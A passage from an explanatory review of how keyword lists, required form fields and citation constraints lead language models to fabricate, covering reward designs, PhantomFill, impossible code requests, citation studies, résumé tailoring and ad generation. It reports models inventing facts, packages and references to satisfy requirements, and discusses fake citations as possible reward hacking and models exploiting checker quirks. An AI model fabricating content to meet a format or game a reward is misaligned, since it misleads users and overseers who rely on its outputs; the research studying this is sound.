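Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average coverage from 0.691 to 0.767 and cut the hallucination rate from 0.037 to 0.020. The gains were largest for prompts with a hidden malicious instruction, where coverage rose from 0.531 to 0.685 and the hallucination rate fell from 0.086 to 0.048. Coverage and faithfulness can evidently improve together. But Gressel and colleagues changed the whole reward at once, so the results don't show how much the subtraction contributed.

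The same weights would favor the wrong headline for the jacket. The accurate headline has a coverage of 0.5 and no hallucinations, so it scores 0.5. The headline with both inventions has full coverage and a hallucination rate of 0.5, so it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The hallucination weight would have to be above 1 for the accurate headline to score higher. A weight of 0.4 is enough for PRISM because every item on its target list is real, so an invented instruction cannot match any of them and never adds to coverage. In the jacket headline, the invented "waterproof" does add to coverage, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

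### Withholding credit from unfaithful outputs

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen and colleagues made faithfulness a condition for earning the main reward. The formula, with their weights, is

reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × search effort

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each claim, an entailment model estimates the probability that the cited text supports it. If every probability is above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average of the probabilities. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5. The first two terms therefore add up to at least 1.35 for a right answer whose claims are all well supported, and to −0.25 for a right answer with one poorly supported claim.

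| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward without gate or faithfulness term | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |

The full reward cut fabrication to less than a sixth of its level under the simple reward, with no loss of accuracy. Evidence completeness, the overlap with claims that physicians had listed, also rose, so the model did not become faithful by saying less. In the fourth row, which is the most useful for designing rewards, adding faithfulness as one more term brought fabrication down to 12.8%. The gate accounted for the rest of the improvement.

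A gate suits the jacket better than a subtraction does. If coverage counts only when the checker finds no unsupported claim, the accurate headline scores 0.5 and the false one scores 0, however long the keyword list is. The checker can even be fairly poor. Suppose it catches each unsupported claim with probability d, never flags a true one, and the source supports s of the keywords. Adding one invention changes the expected score from s/n to

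(1 − d) × (s + 1)/n

which is a loss whenever d is greater than 1/(s + 1). Further inventions only make it worse. For the jacket, s is 2, so a checker that catches more than a third of false claims is enough. If the record supported only one keyword, the checker would have to catch more than half, and if it supported none, any chance of escaping detection would make invention pay.

The medical result may still make the method look better than it is. A right answer is nearly always compatible with faithful evidence, so the model could earn the full reward without making anything up. But no faithful headline can apply all four keywords to the jacket, so a model trained with a gate would have to accept a score of 0.5 or add the line "Compare our waterproof and recycled models" to the accurate headline. If the gate checked only for false claims about the jacket, the longer headline would pass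 and score 1.

Faithfulness checks also have loopholes. Chen and colleagues penalized search effort because a model could otherwise attach many documents to each claim until one supported it. Li and colleagues rejected an entailment score for their summaries because human-written summaries sometimes scored lower than machine summaries that mostly copied the source's first paragraph. A headline that copies the shop's record word for word would also pass any such check, but few customers would click on it.

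A model can also learn the quirks of the checker used to train it, so the final evaluation should use a different checker. PRISM's test scores appear to come from the same judge that supplied its reward, although the researchers had calibrated that judge against human labels. Chen and colleagues trained with a small entailment model and tested with GPT-5.5. They then repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and had physicians check the judgments. The physicians agreed well with the judge (κ = 0.82).

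## What models do when a requirement cannot be met truthfully

A model that cannot truthfully apply all four keywords to the jacket can respond in several ways.

| Response | Example for the jacket |
|---|---|
| Break the requirement | "Men's nylon jacket with hood" |
| Refuse | A note that the record does not mention waterproofing, and no headline |
| Use an escape value | "Insufficient evidence" in a form's waterproofing field |
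| Distort a known fact | "Recycled nylon", when the record lists only nylon |
| Invent | "Waterproof", with no basis in the record |

An escape value is a permitted answer, such as "insufficient evidence" or null (an empty value), that lets a model satisfy a format without inventing content. Distortion and invention are hard to tell apart for a jacket but easier for citations, where the model may change the details of a real paper it knows or make up a paper that does not exist.

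### One question in three formats

In PhantomFill, published in July 2026, Usman gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific answer was invented.

The post and question stayed the same, and only the answer format changed. The models answered in a few sentences of prose, a JSON form with an escape value for every field, or a JSON form with required fields and no escape value. The required fields included overall sentiment (from a fixed list), a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

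| Model | Fabricated in prose | With escape values | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials per model, except for Opus, which had 53 for each form. When fields were required, ten of the thirteen models fabricated in every trial.

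GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 forms with required fields. The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose answers on average, so required fields could hardly raise the rate. Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but the evidence comes mainly from one model.

Escape values worked for GPT-5.5 but not for most of the other models. Gemma 4 26B was the only open-weight model that fabricated less with escape values (60%) than in prose (88%).

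Haiku had a 0% fabrication rate with required fields because it refused to fill in the form. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects JSON would treat these honest answers as errors. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken forms.

Usman also ran five open-weight models with token masking, which prevented them from refusing in prose. They fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials with the escape value, they used it 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction.

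Usman infers that the models noticed the escape value but avoided it wherever using it would have meant giving no answer. That seems too strong, because all 12 uses came from two of the five models. Those two may have been worse at guessing controversy than sentiment.

### Instructions and types of field

Telling a model not to make things up may not help when it must fill in required fields. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction did not reduce fabrication in four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely for Phi-4, which filled the form with nulls, and Opus resisted fabricating with or without it. Usman ran only ten trials per model here, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the test could have missed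 a modest benefit.

Instructions made much more difference in *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes software for planning changes to genomes. The researchers asked models for six values that only their software could compute, such as the predicted number of off-target sites. Claude Haiku 4.5 made up 237 of 240 values with a naive prompt and none with a "coached" prompt. Even with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the number of invented values fell from 233 to 5. Haiku also refused all of Usman's forms with required fields, so the same model can invent nearly everything or nothing, depending on the task and the prompt.

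The type of field matters too. In a second test, Usman used 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its prose answers, none of the forms with escape values and all of those with required fields. The invention was mostly in one field:

| Required field | Kind of answer | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
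| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

When asked for a customer quote, GPT-5.5 wrote that none was available. The paper's abstract mentions invented customer quotes, but its results for this test contain none. The fixed list had no value meaning "unknown", and the model typically chose "frustrated", given a high priority and several earlier contacts.

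The three Claude models fabricated nothing on these tickets in any format. Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of forms, but it refused to fill in any of the 20 forms about a customer. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A program can read such a refusal if it is written to expect one. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so general caution does not explain their refusals.

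*Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models also filled in plausible values for information that regulatory filings did not contain. No model extracted a correct value for mean or peak annual flow.

No published study seems to have repeated Usman's experiment on models released since. The closest follow-up, *Padding to k* (2026), examines forms that require a minimum number of items from a document containing some true ones, and finds that open-weight models pad their lists. It also describes a 2026 study by Yang in which the prompt stated how many errors a passage of learner English contained. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, the number of errors reported by four GPT and Claude models rose 82 to 94% as much, while the number reported by Gemini models barely changed.

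### How far required fields resemble required keywords

Required fields are like required keywords. A program can check for either without looking at the source, and leaving one out counts as a failure even if the source contains no information for it.

The resemblance is weaker in free text. Any value in a sentiment field is a claim about sentiment, but a headline can mention "waterproof" without saying the jacket is waterproof. Free text also leaves room for a qualification, which GPT-5.5 used to avoid inventing quotes. A long product description has this room, like the quote field, while a headline with a tight length limit is more like the fixed list.

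Unlike an empty field, a keyword also hints at an answer. The label "sentiment" does not suggest that the replies were positive, but a shop that asks for "waterproof" presumably believes that the jacket is waterproof. A model may therefore treat the keyword list as information about the product. The record would still not support the resulting claim, but the claim would not be the kind of guess that Usman measured. Unsupported keywords could therefore produce more false claims than unanswerable fields do, but the PhantomFill percentages cannot show whether this happens.

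### Requests for code that cannot exist

Programming requests can contain the same kind of hint. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) includes a prompt for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model, supplied an installation command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models in the study responded as if the package existed. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for people to install the package.

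Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some named packages or features that do not exist, and others had requirements that were mathematically impossible or contradictory. Another 91 requests were nearly identical but solvable. Seventeen open-weight models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave sound answers without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. On the solvable requests, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so they could probably have refused far more often without becoming unhelpful.

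Larger models recognised theoretical impossibilities much better but were still poor at spotting invented names.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible names of things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The percentages are hallucination rates. A model can determine by reasoning alone that two requirements contradict each other, but not that nobody has published a package with a sensible name. The "waterproof" case should be easier because the jacket's record is in the model's input, so the model can detect that the waterproofing entry is missing.

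The wording of a request also seemed to matter. Hallucination rates were 64% when the prompt presented the task as an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests could explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, shops could see more hallucinations in automated product headlines, because requests for them sound like routine work.

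In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. Another 66% came with no warning. The judge model agreed with human labels on these finer categories only 67% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

### References that have to be journal articles

Some requirements are difficult but not impossible to meet truthfully. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Researchers in these areas publish mostly at conferences, so the papers a model knows best are usually not journal articles. The models had no search tools, and the prompt required them to fill in every field and add no explanation.

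Each model answered once with reasoning, working through intermediate steps first, and once with reasoning off or at its minimum. Students then looked up all the references. The table gives the number out of 250, with the first two rows converted from percentages.

| Reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
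| Real, but not a journal article | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Completely fabricated | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| None of these | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |

Reasoning cut violations of the journal requirement from 74.8% to 13.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 66.0% to 26.0% for Gemini. It also roughly doubled the number of distorted references. One model cited Autoformer, a well-known conference paper, as an IEEE journal article and made up a volume and issue. This kind of error is hard to catch because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper.

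Complete fabrication rose for both models, but the increase for GPT-5.2, from 20 to 27, was not statistically significant. (These are raw counts, because one percentage in the paper does not match them.) The increase for Gemini was significant at the 5% level, but the test treats all 250 references as independent even though each prompt produced ten. Of the 57 fabrications that the models produced with reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews, which would suit almost any topic.

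Niimi describes a trade-off in which reasoning models give up truthfulness to comply, but the last row of the table suggests a more favourable reading. That row apparently counts real journal articles, some with minor errors, and it grew from 31 to 163 for GPT-5.2. Most of the references that stopped breaking the rule were therefore replaced by ones that met it truthfully. If all the fabricated references claimed to be journal articles, the share of apparent journal articles that were distorted or fabricated fell from 51% to 25% for GPT-5.2 and from 38% to 34% for Gemini.

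Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average authenticity score from 1.48 to 1.56 and lowered Gemini's from 1.57 to 1.37, on a scale from 0 for a fabricated paper to 2 for an accurate reference of any type. Reasoning caused more of Gemini's references to be wrong in some detail, while GPT-5.2 gained more accurate references than it lost.

Niimi did not run the same prompts without the journal requirement, so the experiment measures the effect of reasoning under a constraint, not the effect of the constraint itself. The instruction to fill in every field could also have caused some of the fabrication. As with PhantomFill, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models.

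In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked older models for five references on each of 144 questions, both with a required range of publication years and without one as a baseline. Requiring the range cut the share of references that software could match to a real paper from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet, and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Almost all the references given under this requirement had a year within the range, so checking only the years would have shown nearly perfect compliance.

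All the date ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, which excluded most of the older papers that models know well. Requiring a survey with eight references in several categories instead raised Claude's share of matched references to 47.5%. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether a constraint rules out the true answers available to the model. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar pattern in ten models, all of which fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent" references than when it asked for "seminal" ones.

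### Requirements that the answer already met

Constraints can cause errors even when the model has already shown that it can meet them. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had already solved. The researchers took five constraints from the model's own correct answer, such as its length or words it contained, and added them to the prompt. They then ran the task again, knowing that the original answer would satisfy all five constraints.

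Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks it had solved before, averaged over the three fields. GPT-4.1 mini retained 76.3% overall and only 50.8% in programming. In a separate test on mathematics, eight models had to include one to 16 keywords from their earlier answers. They met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords.

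Some of the loss would have occurred with any change to the prompt, because a model may have only barely solved a problem the first time. Qi and colleagues tested for this by rewording the mathematics problems at greater length without adding constraints. The resulting drop, which they call negligible, averaged 5.4 percentage points across the six models in this test, compared with 10.6 with the constraints. About half of the measured loss may therefore have had little to do with the constraints.

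The study measured wrong answers, such as incorrect sums, rather than hallucinations, such as false claims about a jacket. Still, it suggests that a model could make more mistakes when given a keyword list, even if the record supported every keyword.

### Why models comply

Qi and colleagues suggest that models attend too strongly to the constraint. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. At each step, the researchers took the smallest set of tokens that held half of the attention and measured how many belonged to the constraints, adjusting for the constraints' length. In seven models working on mathematics, this score was higher for failed answers than for successful ones, especially towards the end.

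The link between attention to the constraints and errors is only a correlation. A model that is already failing to solve a problem may attend to the constraints because it has little other useful information, in which case the attention would be a result of the failure. None of these studies tested whether changing the attention removed the errors, and their tasks did not involve missing evidence.

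Another possibility is that models do not notice that the evidence is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested models that use software tools and varied what a faulty tool returned. The models fabricated in 35.2% of cases when the tool returned partial data, but in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial with the same structure. For one model, DeepSeek, the rates were 25% and 0%. A gap seems easier to miss than a statement that something is unavailable. The jacket's record has such a gap, and an entry such as "waterproofing: not tested" might make a false headline less likely.

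Failure to notice the gap could explain much of what the open-weight models did in PhantomFill, since most of them described the imaginary replies even in prose. It cannot explain GPT-5.5's behaviour, because that model nearly always recognised the gap in prose and always used the escape value when it had one. It also cannot explain why some coding assistants warned about a package and then wrote code for it. *ConInstruct* (2025) likewise found that proprietary models were good at detecting contradictory constraints but often did not mention them, and wrote answers that met only some of the requirements.

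These cases fit better with trained compliance, the idea that training has taught models to satisfy requests even when that makes their answers less accurate. This is plausible because training rewards models for meeting constraints. Models evidently differ in what they have learned. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that, in a test that forbade a particular letter, GPT-5.5 called the task infeasible in 50 of its 58 failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in one of its 189. A model's readiness to refuse also depends on the requirement, since GPT-5.5 never refused when given a form with required fields.

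In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the training explanation more directly by comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered 900 questions about law, medicine and other research, with and without a request for at least two citations.

| Prompt | Base models | Further-trained models |
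|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9% | 34% |
| Question with a request for citations | 1% | 74% |

The figures are estimated shares of answers with at least one fabricated citation. Asking the further-trained models for a longer answer, without mentioning citations, produced a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The low rates for base models are weak evidence that they avoid fabrication, because they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72% with the request for citations.

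Most of the increase from further training appeared in the first stage, when models learn to imitate example answers and have not yet been trained on preferences or rewards. This counts against the idea that a reward for well-sourced answers is the main cause. Naboulsi concludes that such a reward may contribute but that ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results. A model that has learned from examples to do what the prompt asks may therefore put "waterproof" in the headline even if nobody trained it on a coverage score.

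## Keyword targets in résumés and advertisements

A shop that sells a jacket writes its own keyword list and can check it against the jacket. In job applications and search advertising, the keywords come from outsiders. An employer writes a job description without knowing who will apply, and a shopper types a search query without having seen the product page. These keywords describe what the employer or shopper wants, so they give the model no evidence that the applicant or product fits.

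### Rewriting résumés for a job description

Many employers use software called applicant tracking systems to screen applications before a person reads them, so commercial services use language models to bring a résumé's wording closer to the job description. In *Grounded Optimization*, published in July 2026, Indukuri and Agrawal tested what this rewriting does to a person's work history. They made up 25 résumés from 14 industries, with 42 jobs and 188 bullet points in total, and gave a model each résumé with one of five job descriptions.

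Four detectors compared every rewritten job entry with the original, using fixed rules instead of a judge model.

| Detector | What it flags |
|---|---|
| Temporal | A technology released after the job ended |
| Contamination | A cloud provider that was not in the original entry |
| Structural | The loss of more than one bullet point |
| Fabrication | A different company name or a heavily reworded job title |

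Cloud providers rent out computing services over the internet. The main ones here are Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

With no defences in place, the three models made between 2.48 and 5.36 detected errors per résumé. All three are small, older models.

| Model | Errors per résumé | Temporal | Contamination | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.48 | 7 | 55 | 0 |
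| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.44 | 19 | 88 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.36 | 20 | 106 | 8 |

The last three columns are totals for all 25 résumés. For GPT-4.1-nano, 55 of the 62 errors were cloud terms that did not belong in the entry. Many résumés had no errors, while a few had a large number.

In one test, an entry described managing data pipelines with two AWS tools, Glue and Athena. The rewritten entry described the same kind of work but replaced the tools with two from Azure, Data Factory and Synapse Analytics, so it falsely claimed Azure experience and omitted the applicant's real AWS experience. In another résumé, a software intern had three months' experience with the Python tools Flask and pytest. When the target job was machine learning engineer, all three models added experience with cloud services that was not in the original résumé.

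These counts probably miss many hallucinations. Indukuri and Agrawal list inflated figures and invented certificates among models' fabrications, but their fabrication detector checks only company names and job titles. The contamination detector requires either the provider's name or at least two of its services, so it can miss a single out-of-place Azure tool. It also checks only for computing terms, although the résumés came from industries as different as healthcare and real estate.

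### Instructions, checks and temperature

Indukuri and Agrawal then added five defences. The simplest was grounding instructions in the prompt, which told the model to keep every bullet point, leave education details alone, invent no employers and keep figures realistic. The others were a list of technology release dates, a check that restored the original text if a new cloud provider appeared, a count of jobs and bullet points, and a second model that could reject the result.

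They tested combinations of these defences on GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always outputs the most probable next token.

| Defences | Errors per résumé | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 62 |
| Grounding instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions and release dates | 0.12 | 3 |
| The above and the cloud check | 0.08 | 2 |
| The above and the bullet-point count | 0.16 | 4 |
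| All five | 0.12 | 3 |

The instructions alone removed every detected error. This count of zero is a real measurement, unlike the contamination counts in the last three rows, because those rows were produced with the cloud check on, and that check shares code with the detector. However, finding no errors in a sample of 25 résumés is still compatible with a true rate of about 13% of résumés containing errors.

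The instructions quoted in the paper do not mention cloud services, so they may have worked by making the model more cautious about changing anything. The experiment did not measure how well the rewritten résumés matched the job descriptions, so a model that returned each résumé unchanged would also have scored zero.

Two of the three errors that remained with all five defences in place were altered job titles, such as "Senior Data Analyst" becoming "Lead Data Analyst". Indukuri and Agrawal regard these as probable false alarms. That seems generous, because "lead" can suggest responsibility for a team, and an employer who checks references may notice the difference.

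They also varied the temperature, comparing all five defences with none.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no defences | Errors per résumé, all defences | Temporal errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 4 |

At temperature 1.0, GPT-4.1-nano added vector databases to a bank analyst's job from 2017 to 2019, several years before the technique became common. Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that instructions are enough for a capable model at low temperature, and that the fixed-rule checks are also needed at higher temperatures and with weaker models. Their experiments don't test this, because the instructions were run alone only once, with one model at temperature 0. The rise from one temporal error to four happened with every check on, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

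### How much the keywords contributed

Indukuri and Agrawal never had the models improve the same résumés without a job description, so the undefended error rates do not show how many errors the job descriptions caused. Some may come from a general tendency to embellish.

The job descriptions were also designed to provoke errors. One required both AWS and Azure, and another asked for Google Cloud and a recent AI technique. Four of the five featured cloud services, and the contamination detector also checks for these, so the large share of cloud errors partly reflects the test's design.

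The fifth job description was for a generic senior role and is the closest to a control. Five of the 25 résumés were paired with it, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. Indukuri and Agrawal have released their raw data, so readers could probably calculate those results.

Their complete system also puts some pressure on the model by scoring each rewritten résumé against the job description and, if the score has not risen enough, rewriting the résumé again, up to five times. Like repeated prompting for missing keywords, another rewrite cannot truthfully add experience the applicant lacks.

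### Looking for the keyword in an applicant's past

Sometimes the applicant has the experience but left it off the current résumé. Abhinav (2026), in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking*, describes a system that stores old résumés and career records and searches them for passages that suit the job. The added material may support more of the keywords.

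Abhinav tested the system on nine real job descriptions using one person's records, and compared the system's own fit scores with and without the search.

| Person's experience | Job descriptions | Average change in fit score |
|---|---|---|
| Had held a similar role | 6 | +7.8 |
| Same broad field, unfamiliar tools | 1 | +2 |
| None in the job's specialist field | 2 | −8.0 |

The largest gain was 23 points, for a senior data analyst job. The search had found experience with the business software products Tableau and SAP that the current résumé omitted. The other five similar roles gained 4.8 points on average. For the two specialist jobs, in genomics and neuroscience, the search returned passages that only superficially resembled what the employer wanted. This lowered the fit scores, but a low score for an unsuitable applicant does not mean the résumé is unfaithful.

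If the search finds too little, a language model writes suggestions, but the software keeps them out of the entries for named employers and out of the finished résumé. Abhinav saw no invented company names in 18 runs but did not measure a hallucination rate. The system also saves generated text that has passed its review, which looks risky because an undetected invention could come back in a later search as part of the person's history.

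### Invented offers in search advertisements

In search advertising, advertisers bid on keywords, and a search engine shows their advertisements to people whose queries match. The text is usually based on the landing page, which opens when somebody clicks the advertisement. According to *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, including the query or the bid keyword is a natural way to make the text more relevant, and platforms such as Google Ads encourage this. A search for "waterproof jacket" could therefore produce an advertisement that uses the word "waterproof" for a jacket even though the landing page never does.

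Models invent attractive claims even when no keyword is required. *DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Microsoft used to write advertisements for Bing. The model was trained on millions of advertisements written by advertisers, and it learned to add popular claims such as "Free Shipping" or "15% Discount" when the landing page offered neither.

To reduce hallucination in advertisements, the researchers compiled lists of risky phrases and brand names and compared them with the landing page. They used these checks to filter the training data, the finished advertisements, or both. Human judges then decided whether the landing page supported each advertisement.

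| Advertisements | Supported by the landing page |
|---|---|
| Written by advertisers | 92.7% |
| Model without filters | 91.1% |
| Model with filtered training data | 95.6% |
| Model with filtered output | 95.6% |
| Model with both | 97.0% |

With both filters, the model's text was more faithful to the landing page than the advertisers' text was. But some of the advertisers' unsupported claims were presumably true, as with the BBC journalists' additions.

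The output filter removed about 15% of the generated advertisements. If that figure applies to the model trained on unfiltered data, most of the discarded texts were probably supported. Of every 100 advertisements, about 9 were unsupported before filtering. Of the 85 that remained, 4.4%, or about 4, were unsupported, so the filter had removed about 5 unsupported advertisements and 10 supported ones. Microsoft could accept this loss because other models, or text copied from the page, filled the gaps.

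DeepGen's models received only the landing page as input. Another program later used the search query to assemble an advertisement from the ready-made pieces most likely to win the advertising auction for that query. If an invented offer got past the filters and helped to win auctions, it could therefore make up a larger share of the advertisements shown than of the generated texts. The judges rated samples of the generated texts, so their ratings would not measure this.

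### Rewarding clicks and sales

Newer systems train the model directly on what people click or buy. Rewarding clicks requires no keyword list, but it can also lead the model to make false claims, because "free shipping" may attract clicks whether or not the offer exists.

Such training has worked commercially in two large deployments. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to rewrite advertisers' own text and raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model on product titles that had attracted more clicks than the human-written ones, and raised the click rate on a large shopping platform by 1.11%. The main results of both studies concern clicks and other commercial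 measures, not faithfulness. On Facebook, advertisers have to select each new version before it runs, which provides at least a human check.

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese search company Baidu, comes closer to measuring the effect on accuracy. The researchers trained successive versions of an advertising model, adding one reward each time. The conversion reward was the predicted share of views that lead to a click and then a sale or similar result. The semantic reward covered factual correctness, relevance, and avoiding risky content such as exaggerated claims.

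| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above and conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above and variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above and semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties aimed at single tokens | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions but cut semantic quality by a quarter. When the researchers added the semantic reward, quality recovered and predicted conversions dropped by 43%. Perhaps some of those conversions had depended on claims that the semantic reward ruled out. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to several rewards competing during training and slowing each other down. All the figures come from the same early point in training, so either explanation could be right.

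An accurate advertisement on the wrong subject would also lose points for semantic quality, so the score does not measure faithfulness alone, and the paper does not report how much of the drop came from false claims. The full system nevertheless raised actual conversions by 9.19% over an older production model, and 94% of its texts passed Baidu's compliance screening, against 73% for the older model.

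A reward can also reduce unfaithful claims. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* describes a 2021 study in which Xiting Wang and colleagues trained a model to attract clicks and added a reward term to discourage unfaithful phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without that term, the share of texts with unfaithful claims rose significantly. The survey gives no figures and does not report whether the model with both rewards produced fewer such texts than it had before click training.

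### Checking claims against the landing page

*Interactor*, also from Baidu, checks the longer descriptions that appear under an advertisement's title. The model writes a draft, and a judge model compares every feature, offer and brand name with the landing page. If any of these is missing from the page, the judge flags the phrase and the first model writes another draft. A second judge checks whether the text includes useful background knowledge related to the search query.

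The researchers compared several systems and used a different judge model for the final evaluation. A description passed the landing-page check only if every claim in it passed.

| System | Passed the landing-page check | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with detailed instructions and examples | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| Model trained with Chen and colleagues' click-based method | 63.4% | 7.8% |
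| Single draft, trained on clicks and both checks | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| Interactor without written feedback | 70.6% | 12.3% |
| Interactor, second-to-last step | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Interactor, final version | 87.2% | 12.4% |

Even the best system left at least one unsupported claim in 12.8% of its descriptions. In health advertising, where a false claim could do more harm, the figure was 14.1%.

Between the last two rows, the share of faithful descriptions rose by more than seven percentage points, while the predicted click rate fell by only 0.1. Unsupported claims evidently did little to raise the predicted click rate in this system. Descriptions could also meet the background requirement and remain faithful, probably because a search engine supplied the model with the knowledge it had to include.

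The reward shows how large a penalty for unsupported claims can be in practice:

reward = knowledge check + 2 × landing-page check + 5 × predicted click rate

Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An unsupported claim that the judge catches lowers the score by 2 points, and offsetting that would take a 40-percentage-point rise in the predicted click rate. An unsupported claim that raised the predicted click rate by 5 percentage points would raise the score on average only if the judge caught it less than one time in eight.

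Yet the single-draft model, trained with the same rewards, still failed the landing-page check 27.4% of the time. A strong penalty was apparently not enough, perhaps because a low score, unlike written feedback, doesn't identify the wrong phrase. When the researchers let the model revise several times without written feedback, the pass rate was no better than for a single draft.

One example in the paper shows how an unsupported claim can remain after revision. The landing page was for electric pianos and listed door-to-door delivery. A draft ad offered free shipping and a limited-time discount. The judge flagged the free shipping, and the next version replaced it with door-to-door delivery but kept the discount, although the landing-page text printed in the paper mentions none.

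No version of Interactor was trained without the landing-page reward, so the experiment does not show how much that reward contributed. The model trained with the click-based method is a poor substitute for such a version because it also used a different training method and had no background knowledge from the search engine.

### Search keywords in headlines and titles

In an early test by Liu and colleagues at Amazon, the keyword "Stanley Cup" led to text about ice hockey, although shoppers were looking for a fashionable drinking cup. Reviewers rejected 10% of the advertisements in that test for irrelevance and 15% for any reason.

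The researchers then gave the model details of the products that Amazon's search page showed for each keyword. Irrelevance fell to about 1% and total rejections to 2.79%, although the researchers had also changed the writing style between the two tests. A shop that wants to advertise for "waterproof jacket" can also use the keyword to choose its source, by picking a jacket recorded as waterproof.

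The 0.4% of Amazon's advertisements that reviewers rejected for overclaiming is hardly comparable with the 12.8% of Interactor's descriptions that failed the landing-page check. Amazon's headlines had at most 30 characters, and 22% of all rejections were of advertisements that reviewers found too specific. A short, general text such as "Shop jackets today" makes few claims that could be false.

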